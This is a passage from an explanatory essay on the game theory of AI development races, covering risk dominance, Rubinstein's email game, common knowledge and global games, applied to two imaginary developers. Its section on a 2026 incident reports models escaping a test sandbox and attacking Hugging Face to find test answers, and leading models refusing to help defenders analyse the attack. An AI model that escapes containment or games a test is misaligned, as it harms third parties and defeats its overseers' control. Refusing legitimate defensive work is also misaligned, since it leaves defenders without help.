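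Skyrms's repeated game has a similar gap. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium there if the chance of another round is above one half, but it is risk-dominant only if that chance is above two thirds. Fines work the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a fine above 1 for racing against a rival that restrains makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and a fine above 2 makes it risk-dominant. If an inspector's penalties only just remove the temptation to cheat, each player therefore still needs to be very confident that the other will restrain.

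Rivals are rarely identical, so their thresholds will differ. Under Harsanyi and Selten's general definition, mutual restraint is risk-dominant if the two thresholds add up to less than 100%. Suppose one developer puts q at 15% and another puts it at 30%, and both have an L of −1. Their thresholds are 63% and 26%, which add up to 89%, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant even though the less worried developer would not restrain if it thought its rival had a 50% chance of restraining. But if the more worried developer also feared losing more, with an L of −5, its threshold would be 51%, the sum would be 114%, and mutual racing would be risk-dominant.

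### Which criterion predicts behaviour?

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. They assumed that when the two conflict, as in the stag hunt, rational players could rely on one another's collective rationality and choose the equilibrium that was better for both. The assumption is attractive because it seems odd to call two players perfectly rational and then predict that both will settle for less.

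But as van Damme notes, Harsanyi and Selten admitted in the postscript to their book that their arguments were not compelling. The game theorist Robert Aumann had pointed out that talking before the game might not help, because a hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever he plans to do himself. Harsanyi and Selten concluded that players can't be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is part of their idea of rationality from the start. The criterion is therefore an assumption about the players and doesn't follow from each of them pursuing their own interests.

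Harsanyi later stopped giving payoff dominance priority. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses those measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. In the stag hunt, this theory selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

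Some philosophers and economists defend payoff dominance with team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" and then does its part. Two developers that reasoned this way would both hold back in any assurance game. But each would still have to believe that its rival saw itself as part of the same team, so team reasoning doesn't remove the doubt about the rival.

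People do not always choose the equilibrium that payoff dominance or risk dominance predicts. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a laboratory game in which one equilibrium met both criteria, but only half of the subjects made the choice that leads to it.

### Learning from mistakes

A different case for risk dominance doesn't depend on anyone reasoning well. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a group of players who play the same game over and over. Choices that currently do better become more common, and now and then a player picks something at random, which is called a mutation. Without mutations, the group would settle into one of the two equilibria and stay there, but mutations can always knock it out again, so the long-run outcome depends on which equilibrium is harder to leave.

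For example, suppose ten people play Skyrms's stag hunt, and everyone meets everyone else each round. Hare hunters always get 3. Stag hunters average more than 3 only if at least eight of the ten are hunting stag. If everyone is hunting stag, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice, and the group switches to hare. Switching back to stag takes eight simultaneous mistakes.

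If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, three or more of the ten will make one in the same round about once in 9,000 rounds, and eight or more will do so about once in 200 trillion. So in the long run the group hunts hare almost all the time, even if it began by hunting stag.

The number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium depends on the confidence threshold, p*. Mutual restraint breaks down when the share of players who race by mistake rises above roughly 1−p*, and mutual racing breaks down when the share who restrain by mistake rises above roughly p*. If p* is above one half, restraint is easier to upset, and the difference in how long the two equilibria last grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. Game theorists call the equilibrium that survives in this limit stochastically stable. In a symmetric game with two choices and a large enough group, it is the risk-dominant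 equilibrium.

Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) reached the same result for such games with players who know less. They look at a sample of what others did in recent rounds, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make a mistake.

The result depends on how people learn. Suppose players meet in random pairs and copy whoever did best in the last round. Two players who hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet get 4 each, while everyone else gets 3. The others copy them, so stag hunting can spread from a single pair. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys models in which players choose best replies and models in which they imitate, and the conflict between risk dominance and payoff dominance arises in both.

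### Long waits and few players

Learning of this kind can take an extremely long time. If a hundred people play the stag hunt instead of ten, it takes 25 simultaneous mistakes to upset an agreement to hunt stag. At a 1% error rate, that happens about once in 10^27 rounds. A group that had played one round every second since the Big Bang would have played fewer than 10^18. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, play depends mainly on history, so the group stays where it started.

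The wait is much shorter if each player deals with only a few others. Suppose the same hundred hunters stand in a circle, and each hunts only with the neighbours on either side. Everyone hunts stag until two neighbours switch to hare by mistake. Those two and the hunters on either side of them now each have one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag. A hunter in that position does better with hare, so all four choose hare in the next round, six do in the round after, and so on around the circle. Some pair of neighbours will make this mistake together about once in a hundred rounds. Ellison found that in such cases evolutionary forces may decide the outcome after all.

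This difference affects how much weight to give the approach. Sandholm surveyed three kinds of evolutionary model that predict the same outcome whatever the starting point, and argued that only those with local interaction make credible predictions.

The leading AI developers don't resemble either group, because there are only a few of them and they all watch one another. With two players, the long-run argument can fail entirely. Yildiz's *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, considers two players who each choose the best reply to the other's last move. If one holds back and the other races, they swap moves every round until one of them makes a mistake. One mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and a second mistake while they are swapping is equally likely to lead to either one. The confidence threshold therefore has no effect, because a player who looks at one rival's last move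 sees either complete restraint or none.

The models also depend on players repeating the same game many times and surviving their errors. Developers do get some repetition, since they release new AI models every few months and can see what their rivals release. But the most important decision may come only once, because a developer that held back alone and lost the race could not try again, and neither could anyone after a disaster. The payoffs will also change as the systems become more capable, so what a developer learns about its rival one year may be of little use the next.

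If history determines which equilibrium developers end up in, as in Ellison's large groups, AI developers will keep doing what they are doing now. Risk dominance also predicts racing when the threshold is above 50%, but it predicts restraint when the threshold is below 50%. For example, with a q of 30% and an L of −1, the threshold is 26%, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant. Yet two developers who have watched each other race for years may each put the chance of the other stopping at 5%, in which case both would keep racing.

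Even odds are a natural starting point for players who know nothing about each other, but developers have years of evidence about their rivals. A developer that puts its rival's chance of restraint at 5% will race whether its threshold is 26% or 89%, so it doesn't matter to that developer whether the threshold is above or below 50%. It can still use the threshold to see how far its belief would have to move before it held back.

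## Why is it not enough that everyone knows the danger?

A developer that has watched its rival race for years will expect the rival to keep racing unless it has a reason to think otherwise. A high enough estimate of the danger makes a developer prefer mutual restraint, but its rival may not know that this has happened. Suppose two developers separately become alarmed by their own tests. Both now want to stop together, but neither knows that the other does, so each still expects the other to race and keeps racing itself.

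### Levels of knowledge

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001), a book about how ceremonies and media events help people act together, describes two colleagues on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement calls out to both of them to come for a drink. Each cares mainly about the other's company, so each wants to get off only if the other does. One of them hears the call but can't see whether her colleague did, so she stays on. Suppose instead that she sees him look up and search for her, but can't tell whether he found her. She now knows that he heard, but he may not know that she did. If he doesn't, he will stay on, so she stays on too.

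The same doubt can arise at every higher level. If the two make eye contact as the acquaintance calls, they remove the doubt at every level at once. The call is then common knowledge, meaning that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end.

In Chwe's variation, the person on the pavement is one colleague's boyfriend. She will get off whatever happens, so the other colleague only has to know that she heard. Likewise, if one AI developer were so alarmed that it would stop regardless of its rivals, a rival that preferred mutual restraint would only have to learn that. Higher levels of knowledge about what others know matter when each side's choice depends on the other's.

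People can badly misjudge what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. If developers misjudged one another as badly, most could privately want a slowdown and still expect most others to oppose it.

### The Electronic Mail Game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a very large number of levels of knowledge may not be as good as common knowledge. Two players face one of two possible coordination games, and only one player learns which. If it is the game that calls for a risky joint action, that player's computer automatically sends a message to the other's. The second computer confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

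Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, can take the players' places, with the payoffs of the simple model of the AI race (W = 1, L = −1, D = −9). Alder runs tests that show whether the probability of disaster is 5% or 15%, which were equally likely beforehand. At 5%, racing is best whatever the rival does. At 15%, the game is an assurance game, and a developer should restrain only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If the tests show 15%, Alder's computer notifies Birch's, and the computers begin confirming each other's messages. Each message has a 1% chance of failing.

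1. If the tests show 5%, Alder races.
2. If Birch receives no message, either the tests showed 5%, or they showed 15% and the message failed. The first explanation is 100 times as likely as the second, so Birch is about 99% sure that Alder is racing, and races too.
3. If the tests show 15% but Alder gets no confirmation, either its message failed (a 1% chance) or the message arrived and Birch's confirmation failed (a 0.99% chance). Alder therefore puts the chance that Birch has heard at 49.75%. If Birch hasn't heard, it races. Alder can't reach 63% confidence, so it races.
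4. If Birch gets the message but its confirmation goes unanswered, either the confirmation failed, in which case Alder is in the position just described and races, or Alder's answer failed. The odds are the same as before, so Birch races.

The same argument applies to every later message. When the tests show 15%, the computers send 100 messages on average before one fails. By then both developers know the danger, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, yet both still race. If they had read the test results together, mutual restraint would have been an equilibrium.

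(Rubinstein has to assume the first step. Both of his games have two equilibria, so he supposes that the informed player takes the usual action in the ordinary game.)

A more reliable connection wouldn't help. Even if only one message in a million failed, once the exchange had stopped, Alder would put the chance that Birch had received Alder's last message at just under 50%, because that message and its reply are about equally likely to have been lost. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, found that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The second case resembles AI companies whose leaders meet in small groups.

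### How much common knowledge is enough?

Strict common knowledge is a demanding standard, and *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces it with a weaker one called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if every player believes it with probability at least p, every player believes with probability at least p that all of them do so, and so on at every level. When p is 100%, this is essentially common knowledge.

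The p in this definition connects directly to the confidence threshold, p*. Suppose that whenever a certain event happens, such as an announcement, every developer is at least 80% sure that all the others noticed it and understood that the danger is high. If they all plan to restrain after such an event, each can be at least 80% sure that the others will. If their thresholds are below 80%, the plan is an equilibrium. In general, mutual restraint is possible when the danger is common p-belief and p is at least as high as the threshold. (A developer that is also unsure about the danger itself needs a somewhat higher p.)

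In the mail game, the danger becomes common 49.75%-belief as soon as the first message arrives, and later messages don't raise that figure, which is too low for a threshold of 63%. But if Alder's tests could show 20% instead of 15%, the threshold would be 44%, and one message would be enough. Alder could restrain whenever its tests showed 20%, and Birch whenever it heard from Alder. Rubinstein's result therefore requires a threshold of about one half or more, meaning that mutual racing is risk-dominant. Even when the threshold is lower, common p-belief makes restraint possible but not certain, because if each developer expects the other to race regardless of any message, both will race.

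How information reaches developers can matter more than how many confirmations they exchange. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players instead of leaving one to tell the other, and they can then coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose an independent testing body sends the 15% result to Alder and Birch separately, and each message has a 1% chance of failing. Without any confirmation, a developer that receives the result is 99% sure that the other did too, well above 63%.

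### People who stop reasoning early

Rubinstein called his example paradoxical. It depends on players who follow the argument all the way back to its first step, but in experiments most people get only a few steps into reasoning of this kind.

Suppose Alder starts by naively assuming that Birch will restrain as soon as it hears of the danger. After one step of reasoning, Alder realises that its message may not have arrived, and wants a confirmation. After another step, it realises that Birch may also be waiting for a further message. Each step adds one to the number of messages the developers need. If both stop after ten steps, both restrain once eleven messages have arrived, which happens in about 90% of the cases where the tests show 15%.

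So limited reasoning can preserve cooperation, but only if the players start with some trust. If Alder initially expects Birch to race even when Birch knows the danger, one step of reasoning is enough for Alder to decide to race, and confirmations don't change its mind. Developers who have watched each other race for years may well start with that expectation.

### Public events

Eye contact gives two people common knowledge without their having to reason through each level of who knows what. Chwe argues that public ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts do the same for large groups, because each person in the audience can see, or at least knows, that others are watching too. He contrasts emails sent by cc, where recipients can see who else got the message, with emails sent by bcc, where they can't.

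In 1977 the Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread, which had been fixed for decades, and major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and replaced some wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had changed, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed. Apple had the opposite aim when it introduced the Macintosh in 1984. The computer could easily exchange data only with other Macintoshes, so it was worth buying only if other people bought it. Apple advertised it during the Super Bowl, the most popular regular television broadcast in the United States, so each viewer knew that millions of others were watching.

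These examples fit the theory, but they may have other explanations, since a price rise is also easier to notice than a smaller loaf. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a comparison that comes closer to a test, because the content stayed the same. A soap opera affected its audience only when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, where each listener knew that others were listening.

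If every AI developer told a regulator in confidence that it considered the danger high, the regulator would know that they agreed, but the developers would not. Signing a joint statement would let each developer see the others acknowledge the danger.

Chwe adds that, besides publicity, people need a shared way of interpreting the message, so that each knows how the others understand it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

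In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates when information emerged.

| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
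| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet | One team at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | The public knew of the attack but not whose models were behind it |
| July 20 | OpenAI traced the attack to its own models | OpenAI knew, and notified Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement | Everyone knew whose models were responsible |
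| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report | Everyone knew about the warning signs in May |

In May the information was private even within OpenAI. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Rivals could not have responded to any of this, even if they would have found it alarming.

From July 21, every developer knew that a leading company had lost control of its models, and could be confident that every other developer knew it too. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. On a podcast by ChinaTalk, a publication on technology and China, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that the attack made people take such fears seriously because it really happened, after years in which journalists had dismissed them as speculation. But Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter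 on AI, wasn't surprised that a model would hack when its makers had told it to, and thought that human extinction was still a very big jump from there.

Others disagreed about what to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of AI companies published an open letter on slowing down after the attack. But dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to develop more open-source AI for defence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted governments to test all models above a certain capability before their release.

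Some people saw the attack as a reason to compete harder. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack after leading American models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported fears that American safety restrictions would drive customers to Chinese rivals.

So the attack was close to common knowledge, but what it implied about the danger was not. Suppose the attack led a developer with the same payoffs as Alder to raise its estimate of the danger from 5% to 15%. The developer is certain that its rival heard about the attack. But if it thinks there is only a 60% chance that the rival drew the same conclusion, it can't be more than 60% sure that the rival will restrain. It races because it would need to be at least 63% sure to restrain itself.

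Later statements left somewhat less room for interpretation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Amodei published an essay that month calling for a slower pace and drawing on the attack. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, but a columnist in The New Indian Express pointed out that none of them named a rate. Their endorsements made it common knowledge that they were worried, but not how worried they were or what would persuade them to stop.

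Developers' actions were not much easier to interpret. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and because the pause set back its research, it was stronger evidence of concern than a statement would have been. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A rival couldn't infer from the delay how Anthropic had interpreted the attack.

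Six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since taken a joint public position on a narrower point. They met White House officials on December 3 to discuss an AI safety accord they had signed. They agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company therefore knows that the others have publicly accepted the need for controls against the kind of behaviour seen in July. The other milestones CNA listed concern auditors, board committees and internal standards, and none limits the pace of development.

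## What do small private doubts do to mutual restraint?

In the mail game, one developer learns how dangerous the technology is and tries to tell the other. Real developers are more likely to run their own tests and get slightly different estimates of the danger. Game theorists call this a global game, in which chance picks one game from a range of possible games and each player gets a private, slightly inaccurate signal of which one it is.

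*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* by van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced the idea and its best-known result, which covers games with two players and two choices, such as the assurance game. When the errors in the players' signals become very small, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. So a doubt too small to change anyone's mind about the danger can still determine whether two developers race.

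### An investment with an uncertain return

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the result with an example from the 1993 paper. Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests, and θ − 1 if the other doesn't. The number θ (theta) is the *state*, the unknown fact on which the payoffs depend.

Whatever the other player does, investing is best if θ is above 1 and not investing is best if θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, the game is an assurance game, and either equilibrium could result if the exact value of θ were common knowledge.

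Now suppose each player sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus a small random error. Then the only strategy left is to invest if the signal is above ½ and not to invest if it is below. When θ is 0.3, for example, each player would get 0.3 if both invested, but almost certainly neither invests and both get nothing. Making the signals more accurate doesn't help, because the cutoff stays at ½.

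The argument works only if extreme values of θ are possible, even if nobody expects them to occur. If it were common knowledge that θ was between 0.1 and 0.9, each player's best choice would always depend on what the other did, and both equilibria would remain.

### The AI race as a global game

The AI race can be modeled as a global game in which the state is q, the probability that an advanced AI system ends in disaster. Take the simple model with W = 1, L = −5 and D = −9, and suppose the loser also finishes its system, with the same probability of disaster as the winner's. Two racers then avoid disaster only if both systems are safe, which has probability (1−q)².

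| Outcome | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Both restrain (R) | 0 |
| Race alone (T) | 1 − 10q |
| Restrain alone (S) | −5 − 4q |
| Both race (P) | 7(1−q)² − 9 |

If the rival restrains, restraining is better than racing by

R − T = 10q − 1

which is positive when q is above 10%. If the rival races, the lone-restraint loss is

P − S = (1−q)(3 − 7q)

which is positive when q is below 3/7, or about 43%. So a developer should race at any q below 10% and restrain at any q above 43%, whatever its rival does. In between, the race is an assurance game.

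Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two developers in the mail game, each estimate q from their own tests. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 2 points of the true value. Before the tests, every value of q seemed about equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, each developer calculates its payoffs as if its own estimate were the true q.

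### Eliminating choices step by step

The developers can work out what to do by ruling out choices that can't be best.

1. If Alder's estimate is below 10%, it races, whatever it expects of Birch.
2. Suppose Birch's estimate is 12%. The best Birch can hope for is that Alder restrains at every estimate above 10%. The chance that Alder's estimate is above 10% is 76%, but at 12% Birch needs to be 90% sure of Alder's restraint. So Birch races. The same reasoning applies to every estimate up to 13.0%.
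3. Alder can work out that Birch races below 13.0%, and this makes racing the best choice for Alder at every estimate up to 15.1%.

Each further step raises the limit a little. The same argument also works downwards from the other end. If Birch's estimate is 40%, the worst case is that Alder races at every estimate below 43%. Even then, there is a 16% chance that Alder restrains. Birch needs only a 4% chance to prefer restraint, so it restrains.

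| Step | A developer races if its estimate is below | A developer restrains if its estimate is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 16.6% | 32.6% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 30.5% |
| Limit | 21.6% | 21.6% |

The two limits meet at 21.6%, which is the switching point. More accurate tests make each step of the argument smaller, so it takes more steps to reach the same point.

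When q is between 10% and 21.6%, both developers prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, yet both race. If q is 18%, two racers face a 33% chance of disaster and each has an expected payoff of −4.29, compared with 0 if both held back. Neither seriously doubts that the game is an assurance game. A developer with an estimate of 18% sees only about a 0.2% chance that its rival's estimate is below 10%. It races because its rival may have an estimate of 17% and race, and a developer at 17% would race because its own rival may be at 16%. The chain ends with a developer at 10%, who would race whatever its rival did. This reasoning holds even if neither developer's estimate is that low, as long as they can't rule that out at every level of their beliefs about each other.

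### Why the developer at the switching point gives even odds

If Alder's estimate is exactly 21.6%, Alder knows roughly where Birch's estimate is but has no reason to think it is higher rather than lower than its own. Birch restrains if its estimate is above 21.6% and races if it is below, so Alder puts the chance of restraint at 50%.

A developer at the switching point must also find the two choices equally good, because otherwise the switch would come somewhere else. So the switching point is the q at which a developer that gives its rival even odds is indifferent, meaning that the gain R − T equals the lone-restraint loss P − S:

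10q − 1 = (1−q)(3 − 7q)

This simplifies to 7q² − 20q + 4 = 0, whose only solution below 100% is 21.6%. At 21.6%, the confidence threshold is 50%, which is also the boundary for risk dominance. The size of the errors doesn't appear in the equation, so shrinking them doesn't move the switching point.

Harsanyi and Selten reached even odds by asking what players would expect if they knew nothing about which equilibrium would occur. In a global game, the even odds come from the players' information, and only a developer at the switching point holds them. At an estimate of 25%, a developer is 88% sure that its rival will restrain, which is more than the 38% it needs to restrain itself. At 18%, it sees a 10% chance that its rival will restrain, which is less than the 64% it would need.

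Morris and Shin point out that a player can make the same choice without carrying out the elimination, by estimating the state, assuming that the other player is equally likely to do either thing, and picking the better option. But the player must actually make that assumption, and a developer that has watched its rival race for years probably won't.

That history has no effect in the theory, which predicts that two developers who have always raced would both stop once their estimates rose from 20% to 25%, with no announcement or agreement. Real companies seem unlikely to do this. But unlike the standard account, the theory makes a definite, testable prediction.

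The switching point also rises with the fear of defeat. If L were −1 instead of −5, the developers would switch to restraint at 10.5%, almost as soon as mutual restraint became an equilibrium. If defeat were as bad as disaster (L = −9), they would switch at 32.7%.

### If only the winner's system is dangerous

The elimination from the top started with developers worried enough to restrain even against a racing rival. No such developers exist in the simple model, where only the winner's system can cause a disaster, because racing is the better reply to a racing rival whenever q is below 100%.

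Elimination from the bottom still shows that developers race at every estimate below 30.8%, where mutual restraint becomes risk-dominant in this model. Above 30.8%, nothing rules out either choice. In one equilibrium, both developers switch to restraint at 30.8%, and in another, both race at every estimate. Small private doubts can therefore guarantee a race in this model but not restraint.

The next table shows what happens in between, when the loser's system is dangerous but less so than the winner's.

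| Danger of the loser's system | Racing is best regardless below | Switching point | Restraint is best regardless above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the winner's | 10% | 21.6% | 43% |
| Half the winner's | 10% | 25.6% | 86% |
| None | 10% | 30.8% | never |

With these payoffs, restraint can be a company's best choice whatever its rival does only if the loser's system is at least 43% as dangerous as the winner's. Whether the theory predicts a single outcome therefore depends on the technical question of whether the winner's system would prevent a company that finished second from causing a catastrophe. Tan's model is like the bottom row, because the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting.

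However, a little doubt about the rival's character would fill the gap. Suppose each developer thought there was a 1% chance that its rival would hold back no matter what. Restraint would then be best at any estimate above about 97%, and the elimination could work down from there to about 30%, even though nobody expects an estimate of 97%.

### Public evidence

So far each developer has had only its own tests. In reality developers also share some evidence, such as published research, government evaluations and incidents that everyone hears about. A developer can use this public evidence to judge both the danger and what its rival has probably concluded.

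Morris and Shin add public evidence to the investment example. Let τ be the standard deviation of the error in the public evidence, and σ that of the error in each private signal. There is a single switching point, whatever the public evidence happens to show, if and only if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

The second factor is always between ½ and 1, so the condition depends mainly on σ²/τ⁴. If the public evidence becomes twice as precise, the private signals have to become about four times as precise to preserve the single outcome. When the public evidence is too precise relative to the private signals, several equilibria return, because everyone's estimate is close to the public figure and everyone knows it. A player whose estimate is a little above that figure then confidently expects the other's to be lower, instead of thinking it equally likely to be higher or lower than its own.

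Alder's and Birch's tests have errors of 2 points, so by the same reasoning there can again be several equilibria once the error in the public evidence falls below about 4 points. This could help them, because mutual restraint then becomes possible at some values of q where private doubts alone would have made them race, though they could still both race.

Suppose instead that the error in the public evidence is 5 points. There is still only one switching point, but it depends heavily on what the public evidence shows.

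| Public estimate of q | A developer restrains if its overall estimate is above |
| --- | --- |
| 15% | about 36% |
| 20% | about 25% |
| 30% | about 14% |

The overall estimate in the table combines the public evidence with the developer's own tests, which get 86% of the weight because they are more accurate. Yet the public evidence can still decide what the developer does. A developer with an overall estimate of 20% restrains if the public figure is 30% and races if it is 15%, because the higher public figure makes it more confident that its rival will restrain.

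Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements. They also cite what they call anecdotal evidence that briefings on conference calls with hundreds of participants move markets more than the same information given to one trader at a time. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue in their RAND report on AI that incentives will favour acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the global risks.

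But public evidence can also weaken restraint. Reassuring research that everyone reads would make developers race even if their own tests alarmed them, because each would expect the other to be less alarmed.

Developers could try to make their private estimates public by telling each other. Morris and Shin show that this works if a player who doesn't invest is no better off when the other does. It fails if each player wants the other to invest regardless of its own choice, which was Aumann's objection to talk before a stag hunt. The AI race is of this second type, with holding back as the investment. At a q of 18%, a developer that races gets −0.80 if its rival holds back and −4.29 if its rival also races. Birch therefore has reason to discount what Alder says about the danger, though a vague announcement may still be better than none. An outside tester that published its results would not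 have this problem, unless it also had a stake in the race.

### Policies that carry information

If the theory gives a single switching point, a government can work out how a policy would move it. A fine for racing alone, for example, would raise the gain from restraint and lower the switching point. But developers may also infer something from the policy about what the government knows.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, study this with a central bank defending its currency against speculators. The bank's strength is a number, where a bank at 0 gives up without a fight and a bank at 1 can withstand an attack by everyone. Each speculator has a slightly inaccurate private signal of it. Suppose an attack costs a speculator 0.2 and pays 1 if the currency falls. If the bank can't change the cost, the game has one outcome, in which the currency falls whenever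 the bank's strength is below 0.8.

Suppose the bank can make attacks more expensive before the speculators move, for instance by raising interest rates, at some cost to itself. This isn't worthwhile for a very weak bank, which has too little to defend, or for a very strong one, which faces too small an attack. A rate rise therefore reveals that the bank is somewhere in the middle, which helps speculators coordinate.

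If the speculators ignore the rate rise, no bank raises rates, and the currency falls whenever the bank's strength is below 0.8, as before. If they all attack less when rates reach a certain level, banks of middling strength raise rates to exactly that level, and the currency falls only when the bank's strength is below some lower threshold. That threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, depending on the rate the speculators have in mind. So the bank's power to influence speculators depends on how they expect one another to react. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, and they find that it can arise even if each speculator sees the policy itself inaccurately.

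A government that tried to slow the AI race could end up in the same position. Suppose it suddenly ordered every developer to submit its models for testing. Alder might hold back if it expected Birch to take the order as proof that the danger was high, but race if it expected Birch to take it as panic about a foreign rival's lead. The government could calculate how the order would affect each company's costs and still not know whether Alder would hold back or race.

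### Other small doubts

Private tests with small errors are only one source of small doubts. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that other small doubts can select other outcomes. One of their examples changes how Rubinstein's mail game begins.

Suppose Alder's tests show a q of 20%, at which racing is risk-dominant and a developer needs to be 56% sure that its rival will restrain before it does so itself. Alder's computer notifies Birch's of this result, but would have sent nothing after any other result. The computers confirm each other's messages as before, and each message now has a 50% chance of failing. Whether both developers can restrain depends on the other possible result, which was as likely beforehand as 20%.

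If the other possible result was 5%, the argument from the original mail game still applies, and both developers race no matter how many messages arrive.

If the other possible result is 50%, the same reasoning leads to restraint. At 50%, Alder restrains whatever Birch does. If Birch hears nothing, it is two thirds sure that the tests showed 50%, so it restrains. If the tests show 20% and Alder gets no reply, Alder is two thirds sure that Birch has heard nothing and will restrain. Two thirds is above the 56% threshold, so Alder restrains too.

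After twenty messages, each developer in both versions knows that q is 20%, knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. Yet they can only race in one version and only restrain in the other. To predict their behaviour, an observer would have to know what they would believe many levels further down.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove this in general, provided that each choice is best in some possible game whatever the other players do. If a choice survives the step-by-step elimination, some arbitrarily small change in the players' beliefs makes it the only choice that survives. Van Damme and Carlsson's result still holds, but it covers one kind of doubt.

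Whether a 50% chance of a different result counts as a small doubt is debatable. The developers have almost ruled out the alternative after twenty messages, but it was as likely as not before the tests. Weinstein and Yildiz note that Kajii and Morris get a different answer by requiring the alternative to be unlikely from the beginning. Under that rule, no small doubt could force the developers to restrain at 20%, although one could force them to race. The rule makes sense if all players agreed on the odds before they received their private evidence. Weinstein and Yildiz think that real players often never had such an agreement. AI developers probably didn't either, because their leaders disagreed about the danger before any of them had run a test.

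Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, raises a different objection. The theorem relaxes every assumption about payoffs that players might share, which Penta considers too demanding in many settings. In the AI example, if everyone took it for granted that only the winner's system could cause a disaster, restraint would not be a dominant strategy (best whatever the others do) at 50%, so the version of the mail game that leads to restraint could not start.

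Developers can also slow down by any amount, not just stop or race. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the theory to any number of players and choices. As the errors vanish, a single outcome still remains, but which one may depend on the fine details of the errors. Nobody could realistically know those details for the internal tests of several competing companies.

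Developers can also wait. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026), players can put off the risky choice to a later stage. The proof that there is a single switching point requires the variance of the private errors to be below a fixed limit.

### Models of the AI race

Nobody seems to have published a global game of AI development, although several recent models come close. The preprint by Roussel and colleagues comes closest because it includes both extremes. For two equal states, it predicts a race when the cost of catastrophe is below 1.6 and a pause when it is above 8.9, with the Trust world (the assurance game) in between. If each state estimated this cost with a small private error, the method used above for Alder and Birch would put the switching point at about 2.9. The states would then pause in most of the Trust world and end up in a race neither wants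 only in the part between 1.6 and 2.9.

This result is more hopeful than the one for Alder and Birch, who raced in a larger part of their assurance game. The results differ because a state that pauses alone in the preprint may still win safely, whereas Alder is certain to lose if it holds back while Birch races.

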